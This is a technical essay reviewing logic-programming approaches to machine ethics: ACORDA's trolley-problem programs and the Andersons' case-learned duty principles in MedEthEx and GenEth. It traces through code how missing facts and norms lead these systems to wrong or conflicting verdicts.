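`falsum` stands for a contradiction, so the first two lines are integrity constraints. The first discards any scenario without a recorded ending, because a later step compares endings. The second discards scenarios with an intentional killing. The third line defines an intentional killing as an ending in which the five survive and the code labels the killing `i_kill`.

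A preference rule then deals with the scenarios that pass. Its first half eliminates watching if some rescue would kill fewer people:

```
elim([end(die(N))]) <- exists([end(save_men,ni_kill(K))]), N > K.
```

Its second half eliminates a rescue if watching would kill no more people than the rescue does:

```
elim([end(save_men,ni_kill(K))]) <- exists([end(die(N))]), N =< K.
```

If Hank watches, the trolley goes straight and the ending is `end(die(5))`. If he throws the switch, the trolley turns onto the side track. Because John is a human on that track, the computer derives `kill(1)` and then `end(save_men,ni_kill(1))`. Both scenarios have an ending and neither contains an intentional killing. Watching leads to five deaths and throwing the switch leads to one, so the computer eliminates watching and its final answer is to throw the switch.

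### The six cases

The programs encode the principle of double effect, which Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, traces to Catholic theology. Pereira and Saptawijaya take their version from the psychologist Marc Hauser. It permits harming someone as a foreseen consequence of an act that leads to a greater good, but not as an intended means to that good.

Someone has to turn "intended means" into something a computer can derive. In Bystander, the programmer simply writes `ni_kill` into the rule. Most of the other programs look at what stops the trolley. In Footbridge, Ian can shove a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and this rule labels the killing:

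```
end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

A matching rule gives the label `ni_kill` when X is an inanimate object. A death therefore counts as intentional if a human body stops the trolley and as unintentional if an object does. This is a crude proxy for intention, but it classifies these cases well. In Drop Man, a switch drops a heavy man in front of the trolley, and his body stops it. In Collapse Bridge, the switch brings down the footbridge he is standing on, and the bridge stops the trolley. In Man-in-front, the trolley hits a man on the side track and then a heavy object behind him, which slows it down. In Loop Track, the side track leads back to the five, and only the body of the man standing on it slows the trolley.

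The legal scholar John Mikhail found that most people accept the rescue in Bystander, Man-in-front and Collapse Bridge and reject it in the other three cases. The 2009 paper reports these runs:

| Case | Scenarios that pass the constraints | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | watch; throw the switch | throw the switch |
| Footbridge, with a man and a rock on the bridge | watch; shove the rock | shove the rock |
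| Footbridge, with either a man or a rock | watch beside the man; watch beside the rock; shove the rock | watch if it is a man, shove if it is a rock |
| Loop Track, with a man on one loop and a rock on another | watch; divert towards the rock | divert towards the rock |
| Loop Track, with either a man or a rock on a single loop | watch with the man there; watch with the rock there; divert towards the rock | watch if it is a man, divert if it is a rock |
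| Loop Track under triple effect | watch or divert, with the man there or the loop empty | divert if the man is there, watch if the loop is empty |
| Man-in-front | watch; divert | divert |
| Drop Man | watch | watch |
| Collapse Bridge | watch; collapse the bridge | collapse the bridge |

The table omits the plain Footbridge case. Pereira and Saptawijaya added the rock to test whether the moral rules would still work when there was a harmless alternative, and the rules did work. Without the rock, shoving the man yields `i_kill(1)`, so the constraint rules out shoving him and Ian can only watch. This result matches the majority view.

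The version with either a man or a rock needed its own preference rule. The general rule eliminates watching if any scenario, even one with different facts, contains a less deadly rescue. Shoving the rock would therefore have eliminated watching even in scenarios with a man instead of a rock.

The final choices agree with the majority judgments, but Pereira and Saptawijaya picked double effect because it already fitted those judgments, and then wrote a program for each case. Agreement therefore shows that the encoding works on the cases it was written for, but is little evidence that it would work on new ones. The agreement also covers only part of each answer. Mikhail's participants judged whether throwing the switch was permissible, while the program also eliminates watching. Their judgment that Hank may throw the switch doesn't establish that he must.

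According to the philosopher Michael Otsuka, most moral philosophers think it is permissible to divert the trolley in Loop Track, contrary to Mikhail's participants. One way to defend the philosophers' view is Frances Kamm's principle of triple effect, which distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about an evil from acting *because* the evil will occur. Diverting the trolley creates a new problem, since the loop would bring it back to the five. On Kamm's account, Ned, who controls the switch, diverts the trolley because hitting the man will solve that problem, but he need not divert it in order to hit the man.

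To encode this, Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a program in which either a man is already standing on the loop or the loop is empty and Ned can shove a man onto it. They gave the two rescues different endings and redefined the prohibition:

```
intentional_killing <- end(save_men,placing_hitting).
```

Shoving a man onto the loop now counts as an intentional killing. Diverting the trolley towards a man already there is permitted because its ending, `standing_hitting`, appears in no prohibition. Once the endings are defined, changing the moral principle takes one line, which is an attraction of the approach.

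### Three changes to the Bystander program

Each change below starts from the 2009 Bystander program and keeps its constraints and preference rule. The results were derived by hand, not by running ACORDA.

Deleting `on_side(john)` empties the side track, so Hank can now save five people without harming anyone. He can still throw the switch, which yields `turn_side` as before. But the only rule for `kill` requires a human on the side track, so the computer can't derive `kill(N)` for any number, and the rule for the ending requires `kill(N)`. Diverting the trolley therefore has no recorded ending, and the constraint against missing endings discards it. Hank can then only watch, and the five die.

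No moral rule is missing here, since double effect has no objection to a rescue that harms nobody. The program lacks a fact about what happens when a trolley turns onto an empty track. Pereira and Saptawijaya supplied the corresponding fact for the rock, with a clause that gives `kill(0)` when the thing on the track is inanimate. For the empty track, negation as failure could do the job:

```
occupied <- human(X), on_side(X).
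kill(0) <- turn_side, not occupied.
```

With these lines, diverting the trolley has the ending `end(save_men,ni_kill(0))` and is preferred to watching. The lines are safe only if the program has a complete record of who is on the track.

The Bystander program has two opposite defaults. An action fails the first constraint if the computer can't derive an ending, but passes the second if it can't derive an intentional killing.

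The next change brings John back and adds five more people, each with an `on_side` fact and a `human` fact. The rule for `kill(1)` now applies once for each of the six people, but yields the same atom, `kill(1)`, every time. Since the computer can't derive `kill(6)`, the ending is still `end(save_men,ni_kill(1))`. Five is more than one, so the program rules out watching, and Hank kills six people to save five.

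This time all the people are recorded and the preference rule already favours fewer deaths, but the program has no predicate for how many people are on the track. As with the sedated patient in the privacy code, the failure is hard to spot because the computer still finds an answer, and the explanation (one death instead of five) looks sensible.

Pereira and Saptawijaya removed this problem in a companion paper. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA* (2007), replaced the named man with a number:

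```
human_on_side_track(1).
kill(N) <- human_on_side_track(N), redirect_train.
```

If the first line contains a 6, diverting has the ending `end(save_men,ni_kill(6))`, and the preference rule eliminates it because watching kills only five. Watching also wins when both options kill five. With an explicit 0 in the first line, diverting wins, as it should.

But if somebody deletes the line instead of writing 0, the program again finds no outcome for diverting and discards that option. It gives the same answer for an unchecked track and for one that somebody found empty but forgot to record. Leaving the switch alone might be reasonable caution if nobody has checked the track, but if the track is empty, five people die needlessly.

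The last change adds an action. Suppose a brake beside the track would stop the trolley, but it needs a code that only a railway guard knows. The guard takes Hank for a vandal and refuses to tell him. Hank can torture the guard until he gives up the code, and the guard will survive. Add these lines to the original program:

```
expect(torture).
exclusive(torture,decide).
tortured(guard) <- consider(torture).
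brake_on <- consider(torture).
kill(0) <- brake_on.
end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- brake_on, kill(N).
```

Without the `kill(0)` line, torture would have no ending and the first constraint would discard it. With that line, the ending is `end(save_men,ni_kill(0))`. The computer can't derive `intentional_killing`, so torture passes. It is also preferred to watching, because watching results in five deaths and torture in none.

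The preference rule compares each rescue only with watching, so throwing the switch and torturing the guard both remain as final answers, with neither preferred over the other. If the programmer also deletes `side_track`, throwing the switch is no longer available and torturing the guard is the only final answer.

In this case the program is missing a norm. It records that Hank tortures the guard, but no rule attaches any moral consequence to that. The written principle covers the torture, since Hank harms the guard as an intended means. But Pereira and Saptawijaya used the term "intentional killing" for harming someone as an intended means. That shortcut made no difference in the six cases, where every harm is a death.

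A programmer can add `falsum <- tortured(X)`, which handles this example but not mutilation, blackmail or kidnapping. One could look for a more general solution in a fuller statement of double effect. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) quotes a version with three conditions: the act must be "morally neutral" in itself, its net good consequences must outweigh the bad by a large amount, and the agent must intend some of the good consequences and none of the bad. ACORDA's encoding has no counterpart to the first condition, and its preference rule would accept four deaths to prevent five.

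The neutrality condition would exclude torture if the program already classes torture as not neutral. Whether an unclassified act passes depends on which of the two closing rules the program uses. One rejects the act unless the program can prove it neutral, and the other allows it unless the program can prove it forbidden.

The 2009 paper accidentally includes a prohibition that doesn't apply. In the listing for Loop Track with either a man or a rock, the rule for killing the man uses `end(save(5),i_kill(N))`, but the definition of intentional killing requires `end(save_men,i_kill(Y))`. Because these don't match, the program as printed can't derive an intentional killing, and diverting the trolley into the man satisfies both constraints. The reported results exclude that scenario, so the program that Pereira and Saptawijaya ran presumably used matching names. Still, a misspelled name in a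 prohibition here makes the program permit the action without an error message.

### What Pereira and Saptawijaya claimed

Pereira and Saptawijaya could fairly reply that they never offered the Bystander program for empty tracks or tortured guards, since they modelled each case separately. In their 2019 handbook chapter, *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, they call their implementations a "proof of concept" and say that they aim neither to defend the moral views they encode nor to resolve the dilemmas. On this account, an empty side track is a seventh case that needs its own program.

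I think this is a good answer to the complaint that the program has a bug. It also means that a person has to notice when a case is new, and noticing this is a large part of moral judgment. Pereira and Saptawijaya described their ultimate goal as a general framework for modelling morality. They hoped to help give moral behaviour to autonomous agents, which would face situations nobody had written a program for.

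A second reply is that ACORDA's architecture can consult outside sources, including sensors and other agents, which Pereira and Saptawijaya call oracles. After an oracle answers, the computer looks ahead again, because the new information may add or remove options. In the numerical version of the program, a sensor report of zero people on the side track would lead the program to save the five.

The architecture provides for a consultation when the computer lacks information it needs to rank the scenarios, but it is difficult to determine when that is the case. If the track is empty, only one scenario is left, so there is nothing to rank. If six people are on the track, the program can rank the scenarios without a consultation. Only the tie between diverting and torture seems to call for one, and the published trolley programs contain no rule for starting it.

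In the companion paper, Pereira and Saptawijaya also recognised that an agent may have "incomplete knowledge about the action". They proposed as future work that ACORDA should receive the results after acting and adjust itself, for instance by adding integrity constraints. That could detect the error in the case of the six people, where the program predicts one death and six occur, but only after they had died. It would not detect a problem in the torture case, because everything happens as the program predicts.

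### Later systems

The 2016 book *Programming Machine Ethics* still uses ACORDA for the trolley cases but uses newer systems for other problems, according to the abstract of *Modeling morality using logic programming* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2016). One of these systems, Probabilistic EPA, adds probabilities. *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality* (Saptawijaya and Pereira) describes a Bystander case in which the five people may help each other off the track. Each person gets help with probability 0.6 and, if helped, still dies with probability 0.4. Anyone who gets no help dies.

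On these figures, each person dies with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and all five die with probability 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The program multiplies 0.107 by five to get roughly 0.54, compares this with the one certain death on the side track, and selects watching. But the expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, because one, two, three or four people could also die, and the program leaves out those outcomes. If the aim is to minimise expected deaths, the published decision is wrong, for much the same reason that the 2009 program mishandles the empty track. The new program also still has `kill(1)` written into the rule for throwing the switch.

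A second example handles missing facts better. A jury has to decide whether Ian intentionally shoved a man off a bridge, which nobody saw. The program allows a guilty verdict if the probability of intentional shoving is above 0.95 and a not guilty verdict if it is below 0.6. If the jury knows only that the bridge wasn't slippery, the probability is 0.80 and the program allows neither verdict. Saptawijaya and Pereira take this to mean that the jury needs more evidence. Unlike the Bystander program, this one can end without a verdict, because the programmers deliberately left a gap between the two thresholds.

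QUALM, introduced in the 2016 book, replaces intention labels such as `i_kill` with a counterfactual test. The program checks whether the agent would still have reached the goal if the harmful effect had not occurred. If not, the harm was a means to the goal and the action is impermissible; otherwise, the harm was a side-effect.

In one example, an agent diverts a trolley on a foggy day, believing that the side track is straight. On a straight track, the five would have survived even if the trolley had missed the man, so his death is a side effect and the action is permissible. When the fog lifts, the agent sees that the track loops back. On a looping track, the five survive only because the trolley hits the man, so the same test makes the action impermissible. The agent can still explain why its decision was permissible given what it knew at the time.

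This approach gives different results for the three altered cases. In the foggy-track program, diverting the trolley onto a straight track is enough to save the five, whether or not there is a victim, so the program handles the empty track correctly. It doesn't count deaths, so it would need a separate preference rule for the case with six people. In the guard case, the counterfactual test gives the right result because Hank would not have the code without the torture. But the test applies to an effect that is already morally wrong, so someone has to specify in the program that torture is morally wrong.

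Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) also wrote a trolley program, in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, aiming to "displace the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program itself". They criticised earlier work for building the moral reasoning in beforehand. The `ni_kill` label in Bystander fits that description. In QUALM, the program determines whether a harm is a means, but the programmer still decides what counts as a harm.

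Pereira and his colleagues also looked at agents whose moral rules change. In an interactive story, a robot has to get past either a ninja or a giant spider to rescue a princess. At first it considers only its own chance of survival, which is 0.7 against the ninja and 0.3 against the spider, so it kills the ninja. The princess is angry that it killed a man and imposes a rule against harming humans. That leaves only the spider, but the robot's chance of survival is below its threshold of 0.6, so it gives up. She then insists that it rescue her no matter what, and the robot fights the spider and dies.

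As with torturing the guard, killing the ninja was available because no rule counted against it, and the missing norm was noticed when somebody complained. Saptawijaya and Pereira's later update mechanism, EVOLP/R, can switch a rule on or off by name but requires "that all rules be known at the start", so the princess could activate only a rule that a programmer had already thought of. In the QUALM version of the story, the robot doesn't try to save the princess when both of its moral rules are off, so the absence of rules leads to inaction instead of a killing.

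Nobody seems to have continued ACORDA itself in 2025 or 2026, but related work in logic-based machine ethics continues. Saptawijaya and Pereira had suggested future research on the formal treatment of moral argument, and *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) is an example of such research. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) develops a logic for Kant's formula of universal law.

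## Duty principles learned from cases

In the trolley programs, a programmer had to write both the moral principle and the labels it acts on. Another approach is to collect ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and have a computer find a rule that agrees with them. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson have built several systems this way, beginning with the medical adviser MedEthEx and continuing with GenEth, a tool for developing principles in other fields.

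Before MedEthEx, Anderson, Anderson and Armen wrote JEREMY, a program that implements a simple form of utilitarianism. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person and how likely this is, and the program adds up the results. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they accept that utilitarianism is consistent and complete, but reject it because it can allow violating one person's rights for greater net pleasure. By "complete" they mean normatively complete: the theory tells us "how to act in any ethical dilemma" we might face. Ross's list of duties fits intuition better, but Ross left conflicts between duties to each person's judgment. MedEthEx is meant to settle those conflicts with a rule learned from cases on which ethicists agree.

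The learned rule compares two actions and picks the ethically preferable one. It never classifies an action as forbidden or permitted, so a system that relies on it can choose the lesser of two wrongs but can't report that both are wrong.

### Learning when one action is preferable

Both programs use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples marked positive or negative. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which applies the method to legal decisions, describes the goal as finding rules that, combined with background knowledge, explain the examples. In the Andersons' systems, each example is a pair of actions and a verdict on which is preferable.

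A person first scores each action on each duty, using a positive integer if the action satisfies the duty, a negative integer if the action violates it, and zero if the duty isn't involved. For each duty d, the program then subtracts the second action's score from the first's to get the duty differential Δd. A positive Δd means the first action does better on that duty.

Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, illustrate the learning step with a single duty whose scores run from −1 to 1. An ethicist judges that an action scoring 1 is preferable to one scoring −1. That is a positive case with Δd = 2. The program swaps the two actions to get a negative case, Δd = −2, for which the answer should be "no". It then looks for a lower bound that lets the positive case through and keeps the negative case out. It starts with the lowest possible bound, −2, which makes every action preferable to every other,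 and raises it one step at a time. It can stop after one step:

```
preferable(A1, A2) ← Δd ≥ -1
```

A rule requiring Δd = 2 would also fit the ethicist's verdict, but it would be useless for any other case. The looser rule correctly prefers an action scoring 1 to one scoring 0, but it also makes two equally good actions each preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson use these ties to explain why verdicts on untested cases are only "provisional", and they show that entering ties as negative cases raises the bound to 1.

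| Δd | Is the first action preferable? | Rule with bound −1 | Rule with bound 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | no | yes | no |
| −1 | no | yes | no |
| −2 | no | no | no |

The row for −1 is more troubling than the tie because the looser rule ranks an action that does worse on the only duty above one that does better.

The program uses opposite defaults when it applies the rule and when it learns it. When the rule is applied, a query that satisfies none of its clauses fails, and the program treats the first action as not preferable, which is the closed-world assumption again. During learning, the program presumes a preference wherever it has met no counterexample. The trolley programs made their presumption at the moment of decision, by permitting an action if no constraint ruled it out. Here the presumption is built into a clause during learning,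 so an auditor checking a later query sees a genuine derivation and no failed search that would reveal the presumption. The clauses themselves contain no "not", though some other systems learn rules that do.

### Four cases for MedEthEx

MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. Should the worker try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal? Three duties bear on the answer: nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases:

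| Patient's refusal | Verdict | Δ nonmaleficence | Δ beneficence | Δ autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Refuses medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, after hearing false rumours about its safety | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
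| Refuses safe surgery on a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The differentials are the preferred action's scores minus the other action's. In the antibiotic case, trying again scores 2 for preventing severe harm, 2 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy. Accepting the patient's decision, the preferred action, scores −2, −2 and 2, the last because the decision is fully autonomous. The differentials are therefore −4, −4 and 3.

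The program added the four reversed cases as negative examples and learned a rule with four clauses, any one of which is enough:

```
supersedes(A1, A2) ←
   Δautonomy ≥ 3
   or Δnonmaleficence ≥ -1 and Δbeneficence ≥ -3 and Δautonomy ≥ -1
   or Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ -2
   or Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ -2
```

This listing omits the bounds of −4, which exclude nothing. Under the rule, the worker in the dilemma should challenge a refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and would lead to either some harm or a severe loss of benefit, which is reasonable advice.

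Anderson and colleagues count 18 possible cases of this dilemma, which combine three levels of harm, three of benefit and two degrees of autonomy. The rule learned from four of them also gives the right answer in the other 14, which they take as support for their method. But 12 of the 14 are easy, because every duty favours the right action at least as much as it did in some training case. For example, if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that leads to death, she should also accept one that has less serious consequences. The presumption about untested cases makes a difference in only the other two, so the results are weak evidence for it. In both, the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and risks harm but no loss of benefit.

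Anderson and colleagues call the space covered by the clause from the rumours case "somewhat speculative". Because that space contains no negative cases, they write, "we can safely assume" that the cases in it are positive until there is evidence to the contrary.

### MedEthEx outside its 18 cases

Each duty differential can take nine values, from −4 to 4, so there are 9³ = 729 possible combinations. Anderson and colleagues wanted to find out whether the learned rule would work in other dilemmas involving the same duties, so it is worth knowing what the rule does in the rest of this space. Testing every point in both directions against the four clauses gives these counts:

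| Autonomy differential | Points | One action supersedes the other | Each supersedes the other | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4, either way | 324 | 324 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, either way | 162 | 116 | 46 | 0 |
| −1, 0 or 1 | 243 | 138 | 105 | 0 |
| Total | 729 | 578 | 151 | 0 |

The last column contains only zeros, so a normative gap never shows up as a missing answer. In that sense the rule is complete, as Anderson and colleagues require. But they also require consistency, and at 151 points each action supersedes the other. One of these points is the trivial tie, where the two actions score the same on every duty. The other 150 are 75 conflicts, each counted twice, once from each action's side.

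None of the 151 points is among the 18 intended cases, and most are well outside the dilemma. At 105 of them the autonomy differential is −1, 0 or 1, whereas in the dilemma accepting a refusal and challenging it always differ by 2 or 3. It would be unfair to call these errors in the medical adviser, but they matter if someone uses the rule elsewhere. At 30 of the 105 points, one action is at least as good as the other on every duty and better on at least one, yet the rule also ranks the worse action above it.

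Some of the remaining 46 points are closer to ordinary medicine. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, and her decision is not fully autonomous. The operation would probably improve her life greatly but also do her some harm. Trying again to change her mind scores −1 for nonmaleficence, 2 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy, while accepting her refusal scores 1, −2 and 1. Each option then supersedes the other, because accepting does better on harm and trying again does much better on benefit. In all 18 intended cases, any harm or benefit at stake favoured treatment, so the program never had to compare the two.

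According to Anderson and colleagues, the decision procedure outputs Action1 as preferable if `supersedes(Action1, Action2)` is true. A program that tries this query first and stops when it succeeds would recommend whichever action the user entered first.

### GenEth and the inattentive driver

Unlike MedEthEx, which began with a fixed list of duties, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) begins without one. An ethicist enters cases, names their morally relevant features and gives the verdicts, while the program adds duties and widens their scales. The main example concerns whether a car's automated control should take over from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something.

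There are five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The example uses six cases, again with differentials in favour of the preferred action:

| Case | Situation | Verdict | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
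| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | A bale of hay is ahead, a vehicle is close behind, and the driver starts to brake | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
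| 6 | A person is ahead, time is running out, and the driver has not begun to brake | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

After Case 4, the program has learned this principle (`collision` and `harm` stand for preventing them):

```
preferable(A1, A2) ←
   Δlane ≥ 1
   or Δcollision ≥ 1
   or Δlane ≥ -1 and Δautonomy ≥ -1 and Δharm ≥ -3
```

The principle can be tested on Case 6, which is not yet among the program's training cases. The differentials for taking control over leaving the driver in control are 0 for lane and collision, −2 for autonomy and 2 for harm. No clause holds, since the only one with a harm condition also requires an autonomy differential of at least −1. Reversing the comparison gives differentials of 0 for lane, 2 for autonomy and −2 for harm, which satisfy the last clause. The principle therefore ranks leaving the driver in control above taking control to save the person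 in the road.

The bound of −3 on harm causes the error. Reversing Case 4 gave the program a negative example with a harm differential of −4. Raising the bound from −4 to −3 excluded that example, and no counterexample yet had a harm differential of −2, so the program did not raise the bound further. The principle also gets Case 5 wrong, because none of its clauses includes speed.

Anderson and Anderson say that a system can justify its choice by citing the training cases behind the relevant clause. For Case 6, the clause that keeps the driver in control covers Cases 1 and 3, so if an engineer asked why the car didn't brake, the system would cite a driver who steered around an object and one who was rushing to hospital.

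The answer also depends on how the ethicist scores the case. The published scores for Case 6 give preventing harm 1 for taking control and −1 for leaving the driver in control, less than the 2 and −2 in the case with the hay. They also treat collision as not involved, although the car is about to hit someone. An ethicist could reasonably have chosen 2 and −2 for harm, or counted the impact as a collision, with 1 for taking control and −1 for the alternative. Under the four-case principle, these choices produce every possible result:

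| Harm scores | Collision scores | Is taking control preferable? | Is leaving the driver in control preferable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | not involved | no | yes |
| 2 and −2 | not involved | no | no |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | yes | yes |
| 2 and −2 | 1 and −1 | yes | no |

The top row contains the published scores. The second row is a real gap, because the more severe harm score means the case no longer satisfies the clause that favoured the driver, and it does not satisfy any other clause.

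Adding Cases 5 and 6 corrects both errors and gives the principle that Anderson and Anderson publish as their result:

```
preferable(A1, A2) ←
   Δlane ≥ 1
   or Δcollision ≥ 1
   or Δharm ≥ 1
   or Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ -1
   or Δlane ≥ -1 and Δautonomy ≥ -1 and Δspeed ≥ -1 and Δharm ≥ -1
```

If a child steps into the road while the next lane is clear, the driver might carry straight on where the automated control would swerve. Under the learned principle, taking control is preferable because it prevents grave harm, but leaving the driver in control is also preferable because it keeps the car in its lane, and a lane differential of 1 is sufficient whatever happens to the child. None of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in lane and preventing harm.

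Anderson and Anderson treat two actions as equally preferable when the principle doesn't distinguish between them. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, their paper on care robots, adds that the system can then choose any of the top-ranked options. A car built this way could choose not to swerve. They don't propose building such a car, and they warn that six cases do not cover everything an assisted-driving system would do. They expect further cases to refine the principle.

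### Who notices that a principle needs repair

GenEth helps the ethicist more with refinement than MedEthEx did. Anderson and Anderson demonstrate this with a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the system can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or not.

In the first case, missing the medicine would harm the patient, so the system should notify. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm and prompts the user to confirm it. In the next case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, so the system should not notify. GenEth infers a duty to minimise benefit. The user rejects that, so GenEth proposes a duty to maximise benefit instead. But then not notifying, the preferred action, satisfies the only duty in the case less well than notifying does. GenEth treats this as impossible and prompts the user for another reason not to notify.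 The user answers that not notifying respects the patient's autonomy.

A third case, with a much larger benefit at stake, at first gets the same scores as the second but the opposite verdict. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the user resolves it by widening the scale for benefit. The principle is now

```
preferable(A1, A2) ←
   Δharm ≥ 1
   or Δbenefit ≥ 3
   or Δharm ≥ -1 and Δbenefit ≥ -3 and Δautonomy ≥ -1
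```

where `harm` again stands for preventing it. In a fourth case, the patient doesn't refuse the medicine but fails to respond at all. With the existing duties, this looks exactly like the small-benefit case, in which the system should not notify. The user says that it should, because the overseer needs to know that the patient isn't responding. GenEth reports another contradiction, and the user adds a duty to maximise interaction.

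This is a good way to find a missing predicate, which was the hardest problem to notice in the privacy code, but it works only after a person has thought of the silent patient and supplied the right verdict. Until then, the program's principle fitted all its cases and would have left the overseer uninformed. GenEth also prompts users for cases that involve duties, or combinations of duties, not yet in the principle. That could lead a user to the conflict between lane and harm, since both duties are already on the list, but not directly to interaction, which was missing from it.

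The computer could do more of this work. Anderson and colleagues say that their representation allows an automatic check of the principle's consistency across all cases. A search of the 729 points in MedEthEx finds the 151 where each action supersedes the other, and a programmer could show these to an ethicist before anyone used the system. This search would not have found the error in Case 6, because the four-case principle gave a single clear answer there, and only someone who knew that a car should brake for a person could recognise that answer as wrong.

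### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the system's answers with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) agreed with the system's, and a majority of the ethicists agreed with it on every question.

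About 60% of the questions were training cases. Because a GenEth principle always reproduces the verdicts it learned from, those questions can test whether other ethicists share the verdicts but not how well the principle generalises. Testing agreement is still useful because the method depends on consensus. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and he or she agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. They disagreed with it most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma for which Anderson and colleagues had built MedEthEx.

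The other 40% of the questions give some evidence about new cases, although these may be quite similar to the old ones. In the driving section, one asked about a driver slightly over the speed limit and the other about a bale of hay with no vehicle behind. Neither required weighing staying in lane against a child's life. A test can expose a bad presumption if it includes the right question. If the Andersons had stopped training after Case 4, Cases 5 and 6 would have exposed two serious errors. But someone has to write each question, so a high score is little evidence about situations that nobody involved in the project thought of.

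### Hooker and Kim's criticism

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim praise the Andersons' contribution to the field but object to learning ethics from intuitions. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant features of a situation affected people's judgments, and they doubt that professional ethicists do better. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because the survey they cite measures whether ethicists behave in line with their own moral beliefs. The Andersons had argued in 2011 that "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" gives people an expertise that others lack.

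Hooker and Kim also object that the method does not work when ethicists disagree. The Andersons answer that machines should not make decisions in such cases, and that using autonomous systems at all in a field without consensus would be unwise. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to act anyway, since "not making a choice is itself a choice".

The learning method raises another problem for the Andersons' answer. To hold back in a disputed case, a machine would have to recognise the dispute. MedEthEx learns only from agreed cases and extends their verdicts to the whole space, including any parts on which ethicists would disagree. The rule gives at least one action as preferable at all 729 points. The 151 conflicts could serve as a warning to consult someone, but at the other 578 points a disputed case would get the same kind of answer as an agreed one. This is less serious for MedEthEx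 because it only advises a person, who can disregard the advice.

Hooker and Kim's remaining objection concerns autonomy. Suppose a company could please its shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. Hooker and Kim argue that the Andersons would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −2 to outweigh the benefit to one shareholder, but at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit to 10,000. That would follow if the system added up its scores, but the learned rule uses thresholds. If sparing the manager has an advantage of 4 on autonomy, MedEthEx's clause for autonomy differentials of 3 or more ranks it above framing her. No clause ranks framing her higher, however large the benefit. The Andersons chose inductive logic programming partly because they thought simple weights couldn't capture how duties interact.

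Hooker and Kim have a stronger point about what counts as a violation. In the medication example, the Andersons score notifying the overseer as a violation of the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim hold that an act violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with what she plans to do. The patient may not want the overseer to know, but telling him doesn't by itself stop her from doing anything.

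If they are right, both options should score 0 for autonomy. Notifying then has a small benefit and nothing against it, so it should be preferred. But under the three-clause medication principle it ties with not notifying, because a benefit differential of −2 is above the bound of −3 and the last clause therefore holds in both directions. GenEth would reject a user's verdict that preferred an action with no duty in its favour, but the learned principle can produce the same verdict.

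Hooker and Kim propose deriving rules from general principles instead, for example that a machine must not interfere with a patient's plans without her informed consent. This would avoid presuming preferences from a few examples. A person would still have to identify the reasons and plans the principles apply to, so their system could also omit an unforeseen consideration.

### The eldercare robot and recent work

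The Andersons wanted to move from advising people to guiding a machine's own behaviour. They installed a learned principle in a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes virtual and physical versions of a later system. Such a robot constantly chooses between tasks such as charging its battery and reminding a patient about medicine. The Andersons see an advantage over systems that only check whether an action is acceptable, because ethical considerations can also lead the robot to help someone.

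Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out how the eldercare robot decides. It has ten yes-or-no perceptions, six actions and seven duties:

1. Initial data and sensors determine which perceptions are true.
2. A decision tree converts the perceptions into a score for every action on every duty.
3. The robot sorts the actions with the learned principle and performs the one at the top.

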